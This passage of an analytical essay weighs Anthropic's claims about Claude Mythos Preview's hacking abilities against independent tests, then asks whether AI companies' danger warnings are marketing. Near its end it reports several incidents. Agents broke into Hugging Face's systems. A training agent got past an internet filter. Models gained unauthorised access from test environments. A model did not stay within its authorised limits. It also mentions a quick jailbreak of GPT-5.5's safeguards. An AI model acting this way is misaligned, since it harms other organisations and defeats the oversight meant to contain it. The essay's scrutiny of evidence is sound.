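Newport argued that the ability to find vulnerabilities wasn't new. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious unknown vulnerabilities, and it now said that Mythos Preview had found "thousands". On a well-known cybersecurity test, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which Newport considered solid incremental progress. The improvement looks more impressive in the failure rate, which fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. A model that already passes most of a test has few points left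 to gain, and Carlini and colleagues said that Mythos Preview had nearly exhausted their usual tests.

Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until someone can verify them independently. This rule for handling uncertainty would have left readers with whatever they believed before the announcement. He also suggested that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do better on a handful of tests, which is a claim about the model and needed evidence of its own. Much of his evidence came from one experiment by another company that also had a commercial interest.

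### What AISLE gave its small models

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes security flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He showed eight small or cheap models, most of which anyone can download, the relevant code for two of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased, one in the operating system FreeBSD and one in OpenBSD. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked it out fully and another partly.

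Fort had given the models the faulty section of code, often with hints about what to consider. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview whole projects and told it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. Fort acknowledged this difference in his caveats and described his results as an upper limit on what the small models would achieve if they had to find the faulty code themselves.

Searching for flaws is a large part of the work. Anthropic ran its system on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for a total of just under $20,000. The run that found the showcased flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be. AISLE's models didn't have to do this search because they started, in effect, from the end of the successful run.

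A reader then asked whether the small models could tell when the flaw had been fixed. Fort tested seven of them on both versions of the FreeBSD code, usually three times on each version. All seven reported a vulnerability in the faulty code every time, but only one correctly judged the repaired code safe every time. Three models reported a vulnerability in all six of their runs, including the three on repaired code. Because they reported a vulnerability equally often in both versions, a likelihood ratio of 1, their success in the original experiment is not evidence that they can recognise this flaw. Fort added these results to his article and argued that they support his main point that good results depend on the system around the model, including the steps that filter out false reports.

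Other people have tried to replicate Anthropic's findings under fairer conditions, with mixed results. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a writer with a background in penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), describes an experiment by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software. Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and some open models the files that contained the two flaws, without hints, and none of them found either flaw. They still mostly failed when Semgrep told them which part of the file to examine. But Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the security engineer Niels Provos replicated Mythos-type findings with two commercially available models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, by building better supporting software around them. AISLE itself later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models inside such a system, but did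 not claim to have found the OpenBSD one again.

These results suggest that a skilled team could get some of what Mythos Preview offered from older models, though Mythos needed much less help. The results don't cover exploits, because Fort asked his models to reason about how an attack might work but never had them build one. He accepted that Mythos-class models might stand out at building exploits. Anthropic was also most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

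Newport's article shows how one result can be counted several times. He cited Fort's experiment and, as a separate finding, a statement by the head of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader pointed out below the article that the statement described the same experiment. Newport also cited the security expert Bruce Schneier, who had drawn on it too. Newport discounted Anthropic's claims because nobody independent had verified them, but he did not hold AISLE's to the same standard.

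### Tests by people who chose their own tasks

In April, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, published the first substantial independent check, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One set of tests used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

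The institute also built a simulated company network and asked models to take it over completely, which requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It could not complete a separate simulated attack on an industrial site.

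The simulated network had no defenders and no security software watching it, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding is serious for a small business with neglected computers, but it is much narrower than Friedman's claim about any major infrastructure system.

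The institute later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the same one that Anthropic's partners received, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. It took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be luck, but the newer version also completed the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Anyone who judged the warning by the April results alone therefore probably underestimated the model.

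By then, the public could already use a model with similar scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 71.4% on the institute's expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview in the same comparison, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The gap was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 also took over the simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts according to the article, or 3 of 10 according to the institute's later figures. The institute took this as a sign that these abilities come with general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, as Anthropic had said of its own model.

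Two narrower tests did find differences between the models. XBOW, a security firm, had ten experts evaluate Mythos Preview and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. XBOW called it "a major advance" but found it weaker on tasks that required judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. The other test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn known flaws in browser software into exploits. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that Mythos Preview achieved full control on 16 to 18 of the 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on 1 or 2. Anthropic supported ExploitBench's development, so that result is less independent than the institute's.

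Most people who followed Newport's rule would have lost little by waiting, because the institute published its first results within weeks. Anyone responsible for software with unpatched flaws had more to lose by waiting. But they could have started looking for flaws with models already on sale, as Anthropic advised, without having to trust Anthropic.

### One flaw in curl and 271 in Firefox

Curl is a free program for transferring data, installed in phones, cars and games consoles. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it. Somebody else ran the scan for him and sent a report in May. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the report listed five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities, but after several hours of checking, his team accepted only one, of low severity. Of the other four, three were false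 positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that were not presented as vulnerabilities, with few mistakes.

Stenberg concluded that the hype had been "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. He added that this was a single project and that Mythos might do much better elsewhere. He also thinks all modern AI tools are far better at this work than traditional ones, and that any project that hasn't used them probably has many flaws that attackers could find.

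Other AI tools had already prompted between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen for confirmed vulnerabilities, so the bugs that were easiest to find were already gone. But that can't fully explain Mythos's result. Fort, commenting on the penetration tester's essay, said that AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the Mythos scan, and that the project confirmed them all. If all six were there in May, Mythos found one of at least seven. This is good evidence that a specialised system can beat a single Mythos scan on some code, and it counts against the expectation that Mythos would find everything.

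Firefox gave the opposite result. Its developer, Mozilla, had used Opus 4.6 to find 22 security bugs that it fixed in version 148. It then used an early version of Mythos Preview to find 271 that it fixed in version 150. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs* reports that Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Public databases have far fewer entries for them because Mozilla groups bugs it discovers internally under shared identifiers.

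Mozilla collaborated with Anthropic on this work, so it wasn't a disinterested observer. But a company has little reason to inflate the number of security holes it announces in its own product, and Mozilla's engineers had to write and test fixes for all 271. The increase from 22 to 271 is a less reliable measure of the model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the recent fixes to Mythos "and other AI models", and the company had been working since February on getting more out of them. Better methods and more effort may explain part of the twelvefold increase.

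Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, a remark quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. This fits both Stenberg's view and Anthropic's. The model finds familiar kinds of mistakes, but the number it can find in a short time is new. That matters a great deal for a browser with a huge amount of code, but much less for a small program that experts have already searched repeatedly.

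### Anthropic's count and Schneier's objections

Anthropic published its first progress report on 22 May, under the title *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The model had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had then examined 1,752 of those 6,202:

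| What reviewers concluded | Number | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a real vulnerability | 165 | 9.4% |

More than nine in ten findings were real, which is impressive for an automated tool and far better than in the curl report, where only one of the five reported vulnerabilities was real. But more than a third of the findings Mythos Preview rated high or critical did not deserve that rating. Anthropic had reported a more flattering figure in April, 89% agreement, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

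Anthropic projected from these rates that its scans had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. The projection is sound only if the 1,752 reviewed findings were typical of the rest. Anthropic had said earlier that it sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the rest might contain fewer serious ones. Anthropic also said that its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their own software. Outsiders have only the word of Anthropic and its partners for most of those, though some partners gave figures. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, reported 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

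Schneier welcomed the Firefox result in April, calling 271 "an extraordinary number" in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*. By 8 June he was much more critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic PR move and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He found "something fishy" in the data because developers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and he objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

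Developers had indeed patched only 75, or 14%, of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. One of Schneier's readers compared those 75 with the 23,019 candidates, which is misleading because developers can't patch flaws that nobody has told them about. Anthropic said the figure was low because developers were still early in the customary 90 days for fixing a flaw before its finder publishes it, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overwhelmed. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg's account of a flood of AI-assisted reports to curl makes it easy to believe that many were overwhelmed. If the figure was low mainly because developers had had little time, the patched share should have risen sharply by late August, and Schneier's suspicion would be much stronger if it hadn't.

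Schneier's objection to the secrecy is harder to answer. Anthropic had good reason to hide unpatched flaws, but it could have published more about how it chose the findings for review, or let an outside body see the full data. The hashes cover only a small number of documents.

Schneier went further and wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One reader replied that he couldn't know this without the data he complained Anthropic was withholding. XBOW's and Semgrep's results are evidence against his claim, though AISLE's later success with curl gives it some support. His claim was an overclaim by the same standard that makes Anthropic's April headline one. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that, according to LinkedIn, Schneier is apparently an adviser to AISLE, whose experiment he had cited when he called Mythos marketing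 hype.

### On trend overall, above trend in cyber tasks

Marcus's third argument was that Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than its predecessors. That sounds incompatible with a jump in hacking ability, but the AI Security Institute's figures suggest that both can be true. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend.

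The institute made a similar calculation from METR's tests of software engineering, a broader skill. The length of task that models could complete was doubling every 4.2 months when Mythos Preview was excluded and every 4 months when it was included, so the model was close to the trend for software work in general. A commenter on the penetration tester's essay points out that METR may have tested an early version weaker than the one Anthropic launched, so the launched model could have been somewhat further ahead.

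Averaging explains part of the difference. A general index might give equal weight to 20 skills, each of which normally improves by 5 points with a new model. If a model gains the usual 5 points on 19 skills and 25 on hacking, the index rises by 6 instead of 5. Someone who follows only the index would see an ordinary release, even though the people who defend computer networks would face a model whose hacking skill had improved by five times the usual amount.

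A small gain in reliability can also have a large effect on a task with many steps. Suppose an attack requires a model to get 32 steps right in a row. With a 90% chance of success at each step, the model finishes the whole attack about 3% of the time. With a 97% chance, it finishes about 38% of the time, though a test of single steps would show a gain of only seven points. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because a model can retry a failed step, but the formula helps explain how Mythos Preview could complete only six more steps than Opus 4.6 on average and still be the first model to finish.

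Mythos Preview was therefore a jump in capability on the institute's cyber tasks, but probably not in general ability. The size of the jump is uncertain because the test was too easy to show how far ahead of the trend the model was. The institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time. The institute also said it was unclear whether the two models marked a faster trend or a single break from the old one.

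### The general release

About two months after the announcement, Anthropic put a Mythos model with added safeguards on general sale. Marcus responded in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that some of the same people had followed a routine of "scare, hype, release" since GPT-2. He wrote that the world had not ended and that a model that had been too dangerous in April suddenly no longer was.

Anthropic had said on 7 April that it eventually wanted people to be able to use models of this class, once it had developed safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs, so a later release with safeguards was part of the plan. The timing is more awkward, because on 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and it released one within weeks. Its safeguards may have improved quickly, or it may have lowered its standard,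 and outsiders couldn't tell which from the announcement. They had reason to want a check, because when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its researchers needed only six hours to develop a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried.

In October, Anthropic was still limiting advanced cyber capabilities to security professionals who applied for access, so the public did not get everything the company had withheld. The absence of a catastrophe by June is weak evidence against the original warning, because Anthropic had restricted the model and defenders had spent those two months using it to fix flaws. The absence of an obvious disaster after GPT-5.5 became public is somewhat stronger evidence, because that model scored similarly on the institute's tests and far more people could use it.

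### Each claim against the evidence

In this table, "supported" means that evidence from outside Anthropic largely confirms a claim, "unsupported" means that there is almost no such evidence, and "unresolved" means that the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. Some of Anthropic's claims combined two statements, which the table lists separately.

| Claim on 7 April | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
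| The model had found thousands of serious unknown vulnerabilities | Supported | Reviewers confirmed 1,094 among the first 1,752 they examined, and Mozilla and Cloudflare reported hundreds more |
| These included some in every major operating system and browser | Unresolved | Anthropic has published details for only some of them |
| AI could surpass all but the most skilled humans | Unresolved | The model was fast and often successful, but no check ranked it against a range of professionals |
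| It was a leap beyond Opus 4.6 | Supported | The AI Security Institute and XBOW both measured large gains |
| It could carry out attacks without human help | Supported for weakly defended networks | The institute's simulations had no active defenders |
| Non-experts could use it to build exploits | Unsupported | The evidence consists of accounts of Anthropic's own engineers |
| Other developers would soon catch up | Supported | GPT-5.5 matched it on the institute's tests within weeks |
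| The consequences could be severe | Unresolved | Two months of restricted use could not settle this |
| Early access would give defenders a useful lead | Unresolved | Firefox gained a great deal, but most reported open-source flaws were still unpatched in late May |

The non-expert claim is the easiest of these to test. A researcher could give the model to people with no security training, give a comparison group an older model, and count how many in each group produce a working exploit in a sealed test environment. Anthropic's engineers are a poor substitute for typical non-experts because they work with AI all day and know how to get good results from it, even if they have never studied security.

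The value of the head start is harder to measure. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would get access, which suggests that many important defenders had lacked access for the first eight weeks. By then anyone could use GPT-5.5. The partners' gain depends on how many serious flaws they fixed before attackers could find them, and on how many they would have found anyway with models already on sale.

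## Are danger warnings from AI companies a form of marketing?

Later in April 2026, after Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, Sam Altman accused the company of "fear-based marketing". In a podcast interview, he compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, according to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*. The comparison was unfair in one respect, because Anthropic had offered its partners $100 million worth of free use. Altman also granted that some safety concerns were legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to that too, as Fast Company noted.

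OpenAI's restriction doesn't show that Altman was wrong about Anthropic, because both companies could have been using the same sales technique. But a company would also restrict a tool if it thought criminals could do real damage with it, so nobody can tell the motive from the restriction alone. Altman was also not a neutral judge, because his company competes with Anthropic for customers.

### The marketing argument

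People who have no AI model to sell make the charge too. Put together, their arguments run roughly like this:

1. A technology that people fear must be powerful, so fear sells it to customers and investors.
2. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm that AI is doing now.
3. Alarm leads governments to pass rules that large AI companies can afford and smaller rivals can't.
4. AI companies therefore gain from their own warnings, and the warnings deserve little weight.

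Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that fear helps sell AI. He says that companies valued so highly need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. He accepts that the danger may be real, but thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not the people giving them intend it.

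*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, describes two other motives that people may suspect. When AI companies talk about extinction, Jones writes, people may conclude that they are distracting from everyday harms such as copyright theft, bias and environmental damage. When the companies ask for regulation, people start to suspect *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher quoted in SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its ‘superpowers’ and the doomsday narrative* (2026), also sees the warnings as marketing and a distraction, and as an attempt to avoid responsibility. He particularly objects to companies describing models in human terms, which he thinks makes them look more advanced to investors and customers.

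Jones calls all this criti-hype, meaning that companies criticise themselves to advertise their power. Lee Vinsel's word originally described critics. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) explains it as criticism in which people worry about models that "work too well", even though machine-learning systems still often fail at basic tasks. The paper mentions Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. A critic who worried only that facial recognition would identify everyone perfectly would have overlooked the danger to him.

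In either sense, a warning is criti-hype only if it exaggerates what the technology can do. Someone who repeats that Mythos Preview found many security flaws in Firefox isn't spreading criti-hype, because the claim is true. The label may be fair, but only after someone has checked the warning.

### Does fear sell AI?

Fear probably helps AI companies with some audiences. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* argues that presenting AI as immensely powerful and dangerous supports the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, an effective message for raising money. Amodei has argued that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI, with strong safeguards, before less careful competitors do. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. The warnings clearly didn't scare investors away, but the investment doesn't show that the warnings attracted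 them, because they also had the company's sales to consider.

Some warnings also advertise a product, even if the speaker doesn't intend it, because the same ability makes the product both useful and dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made almost this point when he wrote that AI only has to surpass people in enough ways, not all, to become "very useful or very dangerous". Anthropic could hardly have told the public how Mythos Preview might help criminals without also telling security firms how it might help them.

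Warnings about losing control of AI are much worse advertisements than warnings about what it can do. A hospital that wants software to schedule its operations may be impressed to hear that a model can do the work of a skilled programmer, but it will be less impressed to hear that the model sometimes ignores its instructions and breaks into other companies' computers. If fear were only a sales technique, companies would mostly warn about their models' abilities and keep quiet about failures to control them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed such failures in 2026, though partly because other people were likely to find out anyway.

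The journalist Alex Kantrowitz argues in his newsletter Big Technology that if the recent warnings are marketing, they are a massive failure. Politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, just when AI companies needed to grow faster to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. Several heads of AI companies told Axios privately that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI before the 2028 US election. Fast Company asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy attention spans.

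Kantrowitz shows that frightening people is bad for the AI industry, but it could still be good for one company. If Anthropic's warnings make it look more advanced and more responsible than its rivals, Anthropic gets most of the benefit, while its rivals share the harm from an angrier public and stricter rules. Anthropic may also earn the extra revenue this year, several years before the rules arrive. And companies sometimes run marketing campaigns that fail. The harms he describes therefore make a deliberate campaign less likely but don't rule it out, and they do little to weaken Serazio's view that warnings can sell AI unintentionally.

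### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The argument that warnings about future AI dangers distract from present ones is older than the current warnings, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Big bang, low bar* recounts and replies to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test so far. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes and, in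 the later experiments, also how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't make people rate it as less capable of causing immediate harm. If anything, those ratings rose too, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller increase could be due to chance. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

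One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no such fall when they repeated the measurement with 4,800 new participants. They conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right for the kind of distraction they tested.

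Critics of extinction talk often worry that it draws institutions' attention away from present harms. A person can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about bias, but a newspaper has limited pages and a parliamentary committee has limited hearings. A study in which people read headlines for a few minutes can't show whether years of coverage have drawn journalists, officials or research money away from those harms.

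Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that messages about extinction do little to mobilise people. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about everyday life, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

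This finding could support either side. Talking about extinction would be a mistake for a company that wanted to frighten people into demanding rules, but it might suit a company that wanted to avoid pressure over job losses, because few people will campaign about extinction. Deciding between these explanations would take evidence of what companies intended, such as internal publicity plans, and none of these studies looked for it.

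### Would the rules favour large companies?

It is reasonable to suspect regulatory capture, because some safety rules do favour large companies. Suppose every AI developer had to pay $10 million a year for an audit. That would be 10% of revenue for a company that brings in $100 million a year, but only 0.02% for one that brings in $50 billion. Altman raised a similar concern in April, when he said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify doing so.

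Other rules would restrict the largest companies most. A limit on how quickly the most advanced models improve hardly affects a small firm that is years behind, and may give it time to catch up. Whether a proposal favours the companies that support it therefore depends on what it would require and which companies it would apply to.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September, makes proposals that are mixed in this respect. Amodei wants every frontier AI company to give independent evaluators continuing access, which would burden Anthropic and its largest rivals. He also wants leading companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to AI development, and governments to seek cooperation with authoritarian states, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. In most industries, an agreement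 between the biggest competitors to improve their products more slowly would look like a cartel. It could protect each of them from being overtaken and let them spend less on competing.

But Amodei wanted AI organisations to cooperate on safety long before he had a share offering to promote. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) quotes a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an ordinary employee of OpenAI, hoped they could be made to do so. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told The New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. So at least one senior colleague seems to have thought cooperation was bad for business.

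### What a motive does to a warning

Alexander argues that all the stories about a corporate plot are "clearly false". One of his reasons is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists often called the godfathers of AI, also warn of catastrophe. Alexander says that neither worked for a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried and runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so people who play down the danger can have a financial interest too.

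Alexander also shows that some company leaders worried about AI before they had companies. Amodei took part in a debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. This is strong evidence that his concern is sincere, because he had little to gain from it then. It is weaker evidence about how Anthropic uses his concern now, because a company with a sincere founder can still market itself by choosing which of his worries to publicise and when. Alexander's evidence counts against the claim that fear of AI began as a publicity stunt, but it doesn't refute Serazio, who never made that claim.

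Even if all the premises about motive were true, the warnings could still be accurate, because a company can profit from telling the truth. The motive makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, so a listener should raise her estimate of the danger by less, but it gives her no reason to think the danger less likely than she did before hearing the warning.

To discount a warning by the right amount, she would need to know whether the company's interests lead it, overall, to overstate or understate the danger. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a claim by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, that executives and researchers express their fears much more candidly in private than in public. If so, their public warnings are understatements, and a listener who discounts them is correcting in the wrong direction. Outsiders can't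 verify the claim, but it is plausible, since the executives who spoke to Axios were nervous about public hostility.

The people who make the marketing argument don't all accept its conclusion either. Jones thinks that AI systems building biological weapons or attacking critical infrastructure are serious risks, and he complains that the exaggeration makes them harder to address. Senén Barro, who spoke at the same briefing as López de Mántaras, sees no basis for claiming that humanity is on the brink of an existential risk, but thinks AI is now capable enough to cause real concern about cybersecurity. Both ask people to discount one kind of warning and take another seriously, which is more sensible than discounting everything a company says about danger.

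### The pauses and the shelved model

If AI companies' warnings might be marketing, it makes sense to look at what the companies have given up. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

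A second pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

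Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from misconfigured test environments. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* adds that Anthropic had been struggling to check new training environments as fast as it created them.

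All these decisions had costs, but each company also had other reasons for making them:

| Action | What it cost | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of some training, and a delay to its largest run | Repairing its security after a break-in, and limiting its legal exposure |
| OpenAI's September pause | Work with tools on its best models, with no fixed date for resuming | Legal exposure, and a chance to free computing capacity for customers |
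| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | An October launch, and whatever the model would have earned | The product wasn't ready, and GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training | Several weeks of training, and information about its own models | Avoiding another break-in and the lawsuits that might follow |
| Amodei's call to slow down | Little immediately, though it invited limits on his own company | Restraining rivals and looking responsible before a share offering |

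A shortage of computing capacity is a poor explanation for the September pause. If OpenAI had needed more chips for its customers, it could have paused any kind of training and would have had no particular reason to single out work with tools. Pausing that work would make sense if OpenAI was worried about what its agents might do with an internet connection.

Legal exposure is a better explanation. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). But OpenAI was exposed because its agents had broken into another company's computers. A sceptic who says that OpenAI paused only to protect itself from lawsuits therefore accepts that the company had trouble controlling its agents. Similarly, GPT-6.1 Astra may well have been an unready product, but it was unready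 because it didn't stay within its limits.

These actions are therefore good evidence for a fairly narrow warning, that companies can't yet reliably contain their most capable agents. They required a bigger sacrifice than a press release and would have been odd choices for a company without that problem. They are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since a sensible company would pause after a serious break-in even if it were certain that AI would never threaten humanity. They also show that OpenAI was willing to lose a few weeks or one launch, but not that it would give up its lead.

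Amodei's essay is a weaker signal than the pauses. He wrote that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up, citing the Hugging Face attack and drastically faster progress in AI since about the summer. But asking everyone to slow down requires little of him unless somebody agrees, and he added that progress would "still seem fast". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft of the documents for a share offering. That gives him a reason to seem responsible, although investors who are paying for rapid growth may dislike his call to slow down.

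The essay's most demanding commitment concerns outside evaluators. Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said that OpenAI would give them the same access as employees. If evaluators can report freely, they could embarrass a company that exaggerates its models' dangers as easily as one that hides them. The promise's value depends on who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish. Anthropic's recent record gives some reason for caution. In early September, it disclosed that it had not shared its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States, including the UK's AI Security Institute, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation. A law would matter more than a voluntary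 promise because a company can't withdraw from it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Warnings from staff

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, four days before Amodei's essay. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger kept his job after putting the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10% and saying that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

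Employees often have shares, so they can profit from hype just as their employer does. Coxon had given up that incentive at Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there for four months and that employees' shares become theirs to keep after six. Someone who cared mainly about the money could have waited another eight weeks. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would gain value if his warning made AI look more powerful and lose value if it led to a pause. Similarly, Alexander reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

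Former employees may have other things to gain. Kantrowitz doesn't think the warnings are marketing for the companies, but concedes that they can be good marketing for the whistleblower, who may be offered podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a group that campaigns against AI. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. He could hardly have counted on that much attention when he resigned, but people who resign after him might expect it.

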